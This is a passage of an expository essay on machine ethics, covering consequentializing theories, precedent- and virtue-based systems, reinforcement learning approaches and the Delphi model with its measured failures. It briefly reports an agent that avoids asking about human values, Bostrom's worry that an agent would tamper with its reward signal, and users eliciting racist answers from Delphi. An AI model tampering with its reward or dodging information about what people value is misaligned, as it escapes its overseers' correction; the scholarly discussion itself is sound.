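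Philosophers have debated a more general version of the question, which is whether any moral theory can be *consequentialized*, or restated as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the basic method, which is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. This works because an outcome can include the act itself. The ranking can place a world in which the robot has overruled a patient below one in which it has not, even if the patient's health is the same in both. *Consequentializing moral theories*, a 2007 paper, argues that any plausible theory can be restated in this way.

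Duties tied to the agent need an extra step. Suppose two other care robots are each about to override a competent person's refusal, and this robot can stop them only by overriding one itself. If every override counts equally, the robot should go ahead, because one override is better than two. Many people who believe in a duty to respect refusals would say it must not. The usual solution is to give each agent its own ranking, in which its own violations count for more than other agents' violations. This is easy to program, since the penalty only has to apply to the robot's own overrides.

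Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that such a theory no longer gives everyone a single good to maximise. He proves that a theory matches a single ranking of outcomes only if it meets three conditions:

- It gives the same verdicts on the same options whoever is choosing, which excludes duties tied to the agent.
- It always permits at least one option, which excludes absolute prohibitions that can conflict.
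- If it permits one option and forbids another, it never permits the forbidden one in any other situation where both are available.

Brown gives an example of a theory that fails the last condition. It permits any option with at least 80% of the best available well-being. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the theory permits the option worth 100 and forbids the one worth 80. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum drops to 80, and the theory permits both. No fixed ranking gives both results, because the option worth 80 would have to rank both below the option worth 100 and level with it. A programmer could write this theory in a few lines, so some simple moral programs do not correspond to any single ranking.

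The condition that some action is always permitted matters less for machines, because designers usually ensure it anyway. When the car's constraints conflict, it still has to steer somewhere. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* presents five ways to restate theories that allow real dilemmas, and argues that each either creates dilemmas where there seem to be none or relies on unsupported assumptions.

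*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* makes a broader objection, which applies even to standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's. Either the ranking leaves out something the theory treats as relevant, and so gives different verdicts, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive outcome-based theory. For example, a ranking of physical results treats the two cars that hit the dog alike. The designer can add each car's intention to its result, but then the result includes the reason for the action, which leaves little of the idea that consequences alone decide.

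Some philosophers think that restating a theory loses nothing, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The comparison is fair if only conduct matters, since two programs that always make the same choices treat patients the same way. It is less convincing if the programs have to explain their choices. The rule-based program can report that it accepted a refusal because the patient was competent. The program that ranks outcomes can report only that the other outcome ranked lower. Moor wanted to judge robots mainly by their justifications, and by that standard the two programs differ.

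A designer can use the method without settling this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own duty-based theory as a ranking purely so that he can use decision theory to apply it under uncertainty. That is a good reason for a programmer too, provided the program separately records which duty each penalty stands for.

In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore objects to the textbook practice of treating duty, outcome and virtue theories as mutually exclusive. If he is right, some systems have no single correct label, which is another reason not to rely on the survey's exact split between rule-based and outcome-based entries.

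### What both families assume

Whether a system uses rules, outcomes or both, its designer has usually made the same five assumptions.

One assumption is that someone has already described the case. A user scores each option for MedEthEx before the program runs, and the trolley simulations start from 38 or 39 handwritten formulas. Working out that a patient is competent, or that a group of soldiers is attending a funeral, can be harder than deciding what to do about it. But people also separate describing a case from deciding it. A court establishes the facts before it applies the law, and a hospital ethics committee often discusses a written case. A separate description also lets an inspector see whether a bad decision came from the facts or from the rules. Designers can make the description easier by using terms that a machine can detect, as Gerdes and Thornton did when they replaced injuries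 with collisions.

The program also chooses from a limited set of options. The Winfield robot considered about 30 moves, and the aircraft agent Ethan received its plans from a separate planner. The care robot has only two choices, and neither is to ask the patient why he is refusing, as a good nurse probably would. The best defence is that simple machines have few ways to act. A car can steer, brake or accelerate, and a controller that searches a continuous range of steering angles misses little of importance. A closed set of options also let Dennis and colleagues prove that Ethan always picks the least bad plan. Adding "ask the patient" to the care robot's list would be easy once somebody had thought of it, but the robot could not generate that option itself.

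Both families treat the right answer as a function of the description, so the same description always gets the same verdict. Brown builds this assumption into his formal model, where a theory takes an agent and a set of options and returns the permitted ones. GenEth enforces it by treating identical scores with opposite verdicts as a contradiction. Neither family can use an experienced nurse's judgment that two similar cases differ if the nurse cannot say how. The argument for the assumption is that like cases deserve like treatment. If a patient refused in the same way on Monday and Tuesday, with nothing else changed, and the robot called for help only on Monday, the patient could reasonably complain. The assumption still allows for chance, because the function can return several permitted options and the robot can pick one at random.

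People also supply the machine's moral theory. Researchers chose the 0.5 threshold in the trolley simulations and the order of priority in the car. MedEthEx learned its principle from cases, but the Andersons' team chose the duties and took the verdicts from ethicists. A program built this way cannot discover that its theory is mistaken, but it is more predictable, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note of systems that follow guidelines fixed in advance. Gerdes and Thornton add that explicit costs and constraints let programmers, regulators and road users discuss the priorities openly. A machine that revised its own theory might improve it, but nobody would have had the chance to object to the change before the machine acted on it.

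Finally, most designs apply one standard to every user. Vanderelst and Winfield wanted users to have no access to a robot's ethical settings. The case for a common standard is strongest on the road, where people have to predict what strangers will do and a selfish setting in one car endangers the people in another. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that Gerdes now looks for the solution to driving dilemmas in the social contract between drivers, as traffic laws and the courts define it. A common standard matters less for a patient's decision about his own medicine, which affects other people much less. It can still allow for differences between people, because a robot that follows the single rule "Follow the patient's recorded wishes about being overruled" would treat patients with different wishes differently.

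## Character and precedent as alternatives

When a patient refuses a dose, an experienced nurse may recall a similar refusal, or it may be in her character to stop and find out what is wrong, rather than look up a rule or weigh outcomes. A few machine ethics systems imitate one of these abilities, and they test whether a program can work without the assumptions that rule-based and outcome-based systems share.

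A precedent-based system judges a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. The Andersons' GenEth differs because it uses past cases only to extract a principle.

A person of virtuous character has traits that show in many kinds of situation, notices when a situation calls for courage or honesty, and does the right thing for the right reason. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, gives the example of a lifeguard who saves a swimmer out of courage, without first deliberating about the alternatives. A program that performs the same rescue does not have a virtuous character unless something inside it plays the part of the trait.

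### Comparing a new case with old ones

In the 1990s Kevin Ashley, a specialist in AI and law, and Bruce McLaren built Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first codes each dilemma as a set of people, relationships, possible actions, and reasons for and against each action. The program then matches the reasons and reports which apply in both cases, which apply more strongly in one, and which apply in only one.

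A similar program could compare the care robot's patient with the man who refused a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. Both are competent and both refuse, so respect for their choice applies to each. Refusing the antibiotic is much more dangerous, and only that man has a religious reason. The comparison could help a nurse see what to consider, but a robot couldn't use it to decide whether to call her, because a program like Truth-Teller leaves the decision to its user.

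McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, deals with professional ethics in engineering. It stores decisions by the ethics review board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, along with the provisions of the society's code that the board applied. Given a new case coded in the same way, it suggests relevant provisions and past decisions. This addresses the vagueness of rules in rule-based systems. The board's past decisions give the provision that tells engineers to protect the public a content that no definition supplies. Decided cases could similarly give meaning to the care robot's rule about "serious harm".

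SIROCCO still uses principles, and it does not reach a verdict. Stenseke objects that such systems process and retrieve moral data without engaging in moral behaviour themselves. That description is fair, but it is a weak criticism of programs meant to support human reasoning. A hospital ethics committee might well prefer a program that finds relevant precedents to one that gives an answer.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini went further and had a program give verdicts. He trained a neural network on short descriptions of cases in which somebody kills or lets somebody die, with different motives and consequences, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network then classified new cases, though nobody had written a principle into it and its output did not include one. Unlike a system that gives each duty a fixed weight, such a network can make the effect of one feature depend on all the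 others, so a motive that excuses an act in one case can make it worse in another.

Guarini tested a suggestion by the particularist Dancy that neural networks might show how people learn morality without principles. He concluded in 2006 that some classification of cases may well be possible without explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases. Suppose the network accepts one patient's refusal and overrides another's, and a nurse points out that the two cases differ only in the patients' age. Correcting the mistake properly requires deciding that age should not matter and then checking every other case in which it did, which is reasoning with a principle, if a modest one. Retraining the network on the corrected case might also fix the error elsewhere, but nobody would know without checking the other cases.

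Guarini's result therefore supports particularism about first judgements more than about revising them. An advocate of precedent can reply that courts revise their decisions by distinguishing cases one at a time, without ever settling on a complete theory. The reply is good, but it describes something like Truth-Teller combined with a judge, not a network that gives verdicts without reasons.

### Traits learned from other people

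Don Howard and Ioan Muntean took up Guarini's approach and connected it with virtue. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, they argue that moral agents should learn patterns from data about human conduct instead of following rules. They treat virtues as dispositions to respond in certain ways, which a network can acquire. One of their examples adapts the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat" metaphor, in which the people in a boat with limited room must decide whom to take aboard.

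The networks learn through simulated evolution. A population of networks classifies human actions, and the program keeps those that do best and varies their connections and settings to make the next generation. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016), the networks learn to sort actions into right, wrong and neutral. The aim is a network with the smallest set of virtues needed to handle enough moral problems well.

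No such agent exists yet. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi‑agent tragedy of the commons*, notes that the pair reported only partial results, from an experiment in which networks learned to detect irregularities in moral data. Stenseke also calls the full project infeasible, because the search has infinitely many dimensions and would need unlimited computing power. This seems too strong, since evolutionary methods often find good solutions without searching every possibility. A more serious problem, which Stenseke also raises, is that the standard for "doing best" is unclear. If the standard is agreement with typical human behaviour, and nurses typically overrule elderly patients too readily, the evolved networks will learn to overrule them too readily as well.

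One answer is to learn only from people who deserve it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that people identify moral exemplars through admiration. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues turned this idea into a formal account, using the same kind of logic as in their work on double effect. As Stenseke summarises it, the account has four steps:

1. An agent is pleased if an action brings about a result it wants.
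2. It counts another agent's action as praiseworthy if the action pleases it in this way, and admires the other agent for it.
3. If the same agent's actions repeatedly have this effect, that agent becomes an exemplar.
4. When the learner sees the exemplar perform the same type of action in a certain kind of situation, it generalises the behaviour into a trait of its own.

Suppose the care robot observes a nurse who always fetches a doctor when patients refuse medicine, and the patients recover. Because the robot's goal is for patients to recover, it admires the nurse and acquires the trait of fetching help after a refusal. Stenseke objects that admiration here depends on the utility of results, which makes the model consequentialist. He is right about how the robot chooses its exemplar, but the trait it acquires is closer to a rule, "if a patient refuses, fetch help". The robot doesn't record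 why the nurse fetched the doctor, and she might have been worried about the patient or about being sued.

Another difficulty with imitation is that people disagree about who is virtuous. Bauer, a philosopher who prefers a utilitarian design, has also argued that an imitator can only be as good as the people it imitates, and may miss principles that most people accept. Stenseke doubts this, because a student with better judgement or more willpower can surpass a teacher, and can learn from bad people what to avoid. But both replies assume that the student already has some judgement, which the machine is supposed to be acquiring.

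### Courage as a number between two vices

The most complete attempt at a virtuous machine is a simulation that Stenseke published in 2022. It starts from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for flourishing, and treats virtues as the traits that help an agent flourish, which avoids the need to choose exemplars.

A hundred agents live on an island linked by bridges to four others. Food grows on only one of the four at a time, and its location is updated every four days. Each day every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. Those who fall in drown unless another agent who crossed the same bridge that day rescues them, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also starve, but they may ask one another where the food is and beg for some. An agent gains nothing immediately by helping, but may need help later, so a population of selfish agents ends up worse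 off.

Every agent has three virtues, each a number from −1 to +1, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between a deficiency and an excess:

- *Courage* runs from cowardice to recklessness. The agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1.
- *Generosity* runs from selfishness to selflessness. The agent gives food to a beggar if its generosity is above 0.
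- *Honesty* runs from deceitfulness to truthfulness. If its honesty is above 0, the agent tells others where the food is, provided it knows, and if below 0 it lies.

After each response, the program checks whether the agent's flourishing went up or down and adjusts the virtue involved by a fixed step of 0.1. The direction of the adjustment depends on how flourishing is defined. Under a selfish definition, if an agent with a courage of 0.3 attempts a rescue, its courage drops to 0.2 because the attempt put it at risk. Under a definition based on praise and blame, the same rescue earns praise and courage rises to 0.4. A third definition mixes selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, an agent that shared their definition of flourishing and was more successful at achieving it.

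Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 simulated days, replacing agents that died with new ones that usually inherited the average virtues of two others. The table gives the average death rate.

| Definition of flourishing | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not run |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

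The mixed definition reduced deaths by about a quarter compared with no learning. Praise and blame reduced them by about a tenth, but this is less than the typical variation between runs without learning, so the reduction may be partly luck. Copying exemplars made selfish agents much worse, because the agents they copied were the most successfully selfish.

Praise did so little because it rewards every rescue regardless of the current, which pushes courage above the level that saves the most lives. If every current strength is equally likely, a rescue in a current of strength *s* succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2. One agent dies if no rescue is attempted. Two die if a rescue fails and none if it succeeds, so an attempt leads to an average of 1 + *s* deaths. If all agents are equally courageous, so that nobody else would step in, a rescue therefore saves lives on average only when *s*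 is below 0. The best level of courage is 0, midway between the vices. At 0.9, an agent will jump into a current where it has little more than a 5% chance of success.

Aristotle's mean and counting outcomes give the same answer here. This supports the claim that the agents learn something sensible, but it weakens the claim that they offer an alternative to outcome-based ethics. Stenseke considers the objection that this is "consequentialism in disguise" and replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces the action. Before jumping in, a rescuer compares its courage with the strength of the current, but it doesn't predict how many will die.

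The simulation could also be called "deontology in disguise", since "if courage exceeds the current, attempt a rescue" is a rule. Stenseke replies that the traits are meant to produce behaviour sensitive to context, where fixed rules fail. Courage in the simulation is slightly sensitive to context, because it responds to the current, but generosity is not. An agent with a generosity of 0.1 gives food to any beggar, regardless of how well fed the beggar is or how little the giver has left. The simulation leaves out Aristotle's requirement that a generous person give to the right people, in the right amount and at the right time.

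Selfish agents cause a deeper difficulty because the framework treats any trait that helps an agent reach its goal as a virtue. A selfish agent that learns never to rescue anybody has therefore become virtuous by its own standard. Stenseke included these agents only as a comparison and calls their idea of flourishing inappropriate, but that criticism has to come from outside the model. For Aristotle, acting justly and courageously is part of flourishing, so a person cannot choose a goal first and then count cowardice as a virtue because it serves that goal.

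### Honesty as a preferred mix of actions

In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues noticed the same risk that a reward would make their agents consequentialist, and tried to locate virtue outside the reward. They proposed training agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, but ran no experiment. The player is an immigration officer who earns money by checking documents, needs it to pay for food and heating, and can take bribes. No single decision looks like a moral dilemma, but the consequences add up over dozens of applicants. In the simplified version, the officer has eight actions, including accepting or rejecting a bribe, and the relevant virtues are honesty and compassion.

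The agent learns by trial and error to collect points, but the designer also specifies a preferred mix of actions, such as 95% honest and 5% loyal. Training then maximises

J = expected reward − λ × L

where L measures how far the agent's mix of actions is from the preferred one, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The paper's evidence that this produces something like character comes from investment. Two of its contributors, Maree and Omlin, had trained several agents to maximise profit, each with preferences matched to a personality trait. The conscientious agent favoured property and the extraverted one favoured shares, although both had the same reward.

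The officer becomes less honest as the bribe grows. Suppose the officer can only accept or refuse a bribe worth *b* points, and the preferred mix is 5% accepting and 95% refusing. If *p* is the probability of accepting, then L, the average squared gap between the officer's mix and the preferred one, is (*p* − 0.05)², and the quantity to maximise is *bp* − λ(*p* − 0.05)². The best value is *p* = 0.05 + *b*/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. With λ at 10, the officer accepts 10% of bribes worth one point, 30% of those worth five, and all of those worth 19 or more.

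A large enough bribe can sway this officer. A larger λ raises the amount needed, but as λ grows the officer comes to reproduce the mix the designer wrote down, which amounts to following a rule with percentages in it. Either way the officer accepts some bribes at random, and few people would call someone who took one bribe in twenty honest. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest letting the mix depend on the situation, so that an official with a dying relative would act bravely more often than one whose relative is merely sick. That is more realistic, but the designer then has to specify how much bravery each situation calls for, which Aristotle left to practical wisdom.

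Putting virtue directly into the reward is more common. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi encode several moral theories, including virtue ethics, as different reward formulas and observe which behaviour emerges. This makes the theories easy to compare, but it treats them as differing only in what an agent maximises, which a virtue ethicist would dispute.

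### The shared assumptions, one at a time

Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and Guarini's network all start from a case that somebody has already described. Stenseke's simulated agents do too, since a call for help always goes to courage. The fuller design that Stenseke set out a year earlier includes a network that learns which virtue a situation requires, and another that learns to recognise what an action led to. This kind of perception is much of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom, so a machine that had it would differ substantially from a rule-based one. However, Stenseke proposes training the first network on situations that people have already labelled, which would make the machine's perception depend on theirs.

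All of these systems still choose from a limited set of options. Stenseke's agents have only two responses to each request, so a generous agent cannot offer half its food. The immigration officer has eight actions.

Guarini's network still gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same description. This is compatible with particularism, which allows the same answer for two cases that are alike in every respect. Stenseke's agents can respond differently to the same situation over time, because they learn. An agent that ignores a drowning neighbour today may have learned to help by next week. A patient might reasonably welcome such change in a human carer but complain about it in a machine.

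Virtue theorists might hope that a machine with a character would not need a moral theory supplied by people. Stenseke distinguishes learning what leads to the good from learning what is good in itself, and the simulation covers only the first. The designer picks the three virtues and the definition of flourishing, and the death rates show that the choice of definition matters more than anything the agents do for themselves. Howard and Muntean come closest to doing without a supplied theory, because in their plan the virtues emerge from evolution, but people still choose the data and the test of success.

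Character offers the clearest alternative to a single standard for every user. Plato and Aristotle tied virtue to function, so a good knife is a sharp one. On this view, a robot companion for the elderly and a self-driving car need different virtues. But the idea can easily become too broad. Ohlhorst suggests that in a way all development of competent AI aims at virtues. If so, an accurate spam filter has a virtue, though hardly a moral one. And designers of ordinary rule-based systems already adapt their rules to each machine's job.

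Another dispute is whether any of this could produce practical wisdom. Groff and Symons (2023) argue that practical wisdom is a power that works neither by rules nor by generalising, and that nobody can program it. Stenseke answers a simpler version of the argument by comparing machines with brains. Each neuron follows a simple rule, firing fully or not at all, yet a person with 86 billion of them can act virtuously without following rules in that sense. The comparison shows that a system with simple parts need not be simple. Groff and Symons could still reply that a brain has powers that a program lacks. But their view depends on a disputed metaphysics of powers, so a reader who rejects that metaphysics has no reason to accept their conclusion about machines.

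### Whether rules and a calculator would do the same work

Bauer argues that designers can get the benefits of virtue without building virtue into a machine. His alternative to Howard and Muntean's agent is a *two-level utilitarian* machine, based on R. M. Hare's moral theory. At the first level, the machine follows established moral rules, which it can add to as it learns. At the second, a utility calculator takes over when the rules conflict. Such a machine would be as dependable as a person of good character and would improve with experience, and people could inspect its rules. Lucas and Comstock had earlier proposed a version that does the reverse, calculating whenever it can and using rules when time is short.

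Some philosophers think that adding a calculator undermines people's trust in the rules. Bauer first replied that a machine does not lose confidence in its rules, and later that people might trust a system more if it had a definite way to resolve conflicts. But when the care robot's rules conflict over the refused dose, the calculator still needs *w*, the penalty for overriding the patient, as a purely outcome-based robot does.

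Bauer's argument fits the existing virtue systems well. Stenseke's agents act on simple rules, such as attempting a rescue when the current is weak enough, and adjust them according to results. Under the mixed definition of flourishing, this is close to two-level utilitarianism, even though the agents never calculate when they choose. Stenseke's defence is that character produces the action, but this does not distinguish the agents from Bauer's machine, in which the rules normally produce the action too.

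The argument is weaker against virtue ethics itself, which also requires perception and good reasons. Bauer's machine needs someone or something to notice that a refusal comes from fear, because its rules do not. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* finds serious problems in both Bauer's model and Howard and Muntean's, and traces them to the complicated relationship between human thinking and moral reasoning. Stenseke doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior and favours a combination, because a virtuous agent would also respect important rules and consider outcomes. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), keeps the virtue framework but adds a paper on the problems of using any normative theory to design moral machines.

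### Whether a virtuous engineer would build one

The philosopher Tonkens raised a different kind of objection in 2012, which would apply even if the engineering succeeded. If a machine is to follow virtue ethics, then virtue ethics should permit building it, and Tonkens argues that it does not. Machine ethics aims to create autonomous moral agents, and moral agents deserve respect. Their makers would nevertheless create them for a purpose, such as fighting wars or providing sex, and assign them work without their consent. This is unjust, and a just person would not do it. Making the machine unable to refuse would avoid open conflict, but it would also remove the autonomy that the field was trying to achieve.

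Tonkens sees two ways to avoid the objection. It may not apply to a machine that only advises people, so a virtue-based counterpart of MedEthEx would be acceptable. Giving a robot some say in its own purpose would also show respect for its autonomy, though Tonkens doubts that developers intend to do so.

Stenseke replies by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. A helicopter that flies without a pilot is autonomous in an engineer's sense, but it did not choose to go and could not have refused. Stenseke recommends building machines that serve human ends, as long as the machines do not suffer and nobody violates any moral autonomy they have. An agent consisting of three numbers in an island simulation clearly meets both conditions.

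The reply works for every system built so far, but it gives up the kind of machine Tonkens was criticizing, one that is virtuous in the full sense, with a character of its own and the ability to act on it. If a designer avoids the objection by making a machine that cannot decline, the machine performs generous actions without being generous. That may be enough for the care robot's patient, who mainly needs someone to notice why he is refusing.

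## Moral judgement learned from examples and rewards

Rules and outcomes may be common partly because a programmer can write down a list of duties or a formula, but not everything an experienced nurse notices. A system that learns could in principle pick up judgements that nobody can state. The Andersons' programs, Guarini's network and Stenseke's simulated agents all learned, but from a few cases or in a tiny world. Researchers have since trained agents on rewards in many games and simulations, and language models on millions of human judgements. This work still uses rules and outcomes, but it also draws moral content from the approval of a chosen group of people.

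### Acting without knowing what people value

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The program looks for a *policy*, a choice of action for every state, that maximises the expected value of

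R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and the action at each step. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

Reinforcement learning extends the expected-utility calculation over many steps, but the program can discover what its actions lead to. If overruling a patient on Monday makes him hide his pills on Friday, a care robot can learn the connection even if no programmer predicted it. Someone still has to decide how much to reduce the robot's reward when a patient hides a pill.

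Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to reduce how much the designer must decide in advance. They objected that MedEthEx must be given its duties before it can learn anything. Their design is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which what people value is a hidden fact about the world that the agent can only infer from what it observes. The agent starts with a probability for each of several possible utility functions and updates these probabilities after every observation, such as a person's answer.

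For the care robot, accepting the refusal scores −2 and calling the nurse scores −0.5 − *w*, where *w* is the penalty for overriding the patient. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to *w* being 1 or 3. Calling then scores −2.5 on average, so the robot accepts. Now suppose it can first ask the patient how much he would mind being overridden, and he answers truthfully. It will call if *w* is 1, scoring −1.5, and accept if *w* is 3, scoring −2. The average is −1.75, so asking is worthwhile unless the question itself carries a penalty of more than 0.25.

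Stuart Armstrong showed in 2015 that a similar agent might avoid asking. His agent judged the future by its present mixture of possible utility functions. If the care robot worked this way, its present average for *w* would be 2, and it would score calling at −2.5. By asking, it might learn that *w* is 1 and then call, which would be a mistake by its old average, so it would see only a downside in asking. Abel and colleagues avoid this by treating the true utility function as fixed. New evidence changes the agent's estimate of the function but not its goal, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

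They ran their design on two toy dilemmas, one of them Armstrong's "Cake or Death", in which the agent does not know whether baking cakes or killing people is right. Baking earns 1 if cakes are right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and everything else earns 0. With equal odds, killing at once earns 1.5 on average. Asking first and then acting earns 2, less a discount for the delay, so a patient agent asks. But an agent with nobody to ask would kill, because the designer set no penalty for killing wrongly, and uncertainty about values makes an agent cautious only if some of the values it considers possible give it a reason to be.

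The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued against reinforcement learning as a basis for ethical machines because a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that this applies only to an agent whose goal is to receive reward. An agent that knows its reward function judges its plans by that function, and would rate tampering with the signal poorly. This reply is sound when the function is known, but their own agent has to infer it from people, so its behaviour depends on how well the designer has modelled the evidence. If a robot's model treats every "I don't mind" as sincere, it could learn the wrong *w* from a patient who only wants to be left alone.

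Learning from ordinary conduct takes less work. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical whatever goal people are pursuing. It combines a policy learned from people with the policy that best achieves the task, so the designer can concentrate on the task. The assumption is reasonable for plain wrongs that few people commit, such as hitting bystanders, but weak where a common habit is itself the problem.

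### What the reinforcement learning papers count as ethics

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues ended in 2018 and found few systems that relied purely on learning. A later review, by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, covers work published before 4 January 2024. The team searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with any of eight names for the field, including "value alignment", and got 605 results. Their introduction gives 62 relevant papers and their account of the selection gives 48. The table that sorts papers by moral theory contains 43 different ones, two of them in two rows:

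| Moral basis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Values of human experts or other people | 13 |
| Rules | 12 |
| Outcomes | 11 |
| Virtue ethics | 4 |
| Other or unspecified | 5 |

Rules and outcomes together account for 23 of the 43 papers, or 53%, compared with at least 70% in the earlier survey. Rules make up about the same share as before (28%, against 30% for systems that used only rules). Virtue ethics has gone from no pure examples to four. The largest group follows no ethical theory and trains the agent to match what particular people do or approve.

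The count of consequentialist papers is probably too high. Most of the papers do not state their ethical approach, and the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. A paper could therefore be counted as consequentialist simply because its agent maximises a reward, as nearly all such agents do.

Researchers most often add ethics by modifying the reward function, as they do in 22 papers. In two of these, an agent learns to play a vegan version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. In a "public civility game", an agent finds rubbish blocking its path and has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Some designs reward the ethical act alongside the main goal, while others treat ethics as a constraint, with or without a penalty for breaking it. These options correspond to the costs and constraints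 of the self-driving car, so researchers still have to choose between outcomes and rules when they design the reward.

Unlike a hand-written system, an agent that learns from penalties may have to do something wrong to find out that it is wrong. This is harmless in Pac-Man, but a care robot could harm patients while it learns. Some researchers therefore require ethical behaviour during training as well, which means telling the agent in advance what to avoid.

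There is little evidence that these methods work. The research teams seldom shared test settings, and they generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics, not with rival approaches. Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some examples concern ethics, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Their table of whose ethics the agent follows, whether the designer's, the user's or an expert's, lists only 14 papers. They warn that researchers who build on the other papers could pass on unreported biases.

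### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported more than four million queries from the public. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller account.

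The team started from UNICORN, a model for answering common-sense questions that builds on a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgements came from four existing datasets:

- about 1.5 million on everyday situations
- 144,000 on the actions of characters in short stories
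- 28,000 on social media posts that might be offensive or prejudiced
- 21,000 on situations with a clear right answer

Software generated more examples from the existing ones. For instance, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the correct reply.

Delphi needs no list of duties or scores. Its user describes a case in an ordinary sentence, which removes much of the coding that MedEthEx required. Its judgements also change with context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The team wrote 259 further situations in which added details change the verdict, and Delphi was 16.1% more accurate on them than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

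On examples that Delphi had not seen, the team measured how often each system matched the crowdworkers' labels:

| System | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not give a language model the full ability to predict moral judgements, and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The table supports a weaker claim. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 percentage points without changing any of its parameters, and took it past GPT-4, which was given none. So part of the gap probably reflects how the crowdworkers used their labels rather than a difference in moral understanding. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or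 roughly 1,700 judgements. The models compared are also now several generations old.

The score is also limited because it groups "good" with "up to you" and shows only whether Delphi separates these from "bad". It measures agreement with the kind of people who supplied the data, who were mostly educated white Americans.

### Failures

Visitors to the website soon got Delphi to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but not $15 billion. The institute added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept a set of conditions.

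Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rejection rate was 6% for identities based on wealth and class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rejection rate to 0.2%.

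That change points to an ambiguity in the wording. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about morality or about how the world treats poor people. Some of the 1.3% may therefore accurately describe an unjust world. A care robot that consulted such a model would face the same ambiguity with "elderly patients decide about their own medicine".

Delphi also handled cultural differences unevenly. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

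### Whether predicting a judgement means making one

Delphi's best-known critics, Talat, Blix and colleagues, responded within weeks with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which examined the project in detail. A peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), extended the argument to any system that computes moral verdicts from text. The critics call such systems unsafe at any level of accuracy.

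Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is a medical matter, and output that Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious one. Short sentences are also ambiguous. One of the project's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", could mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing someone who has one.

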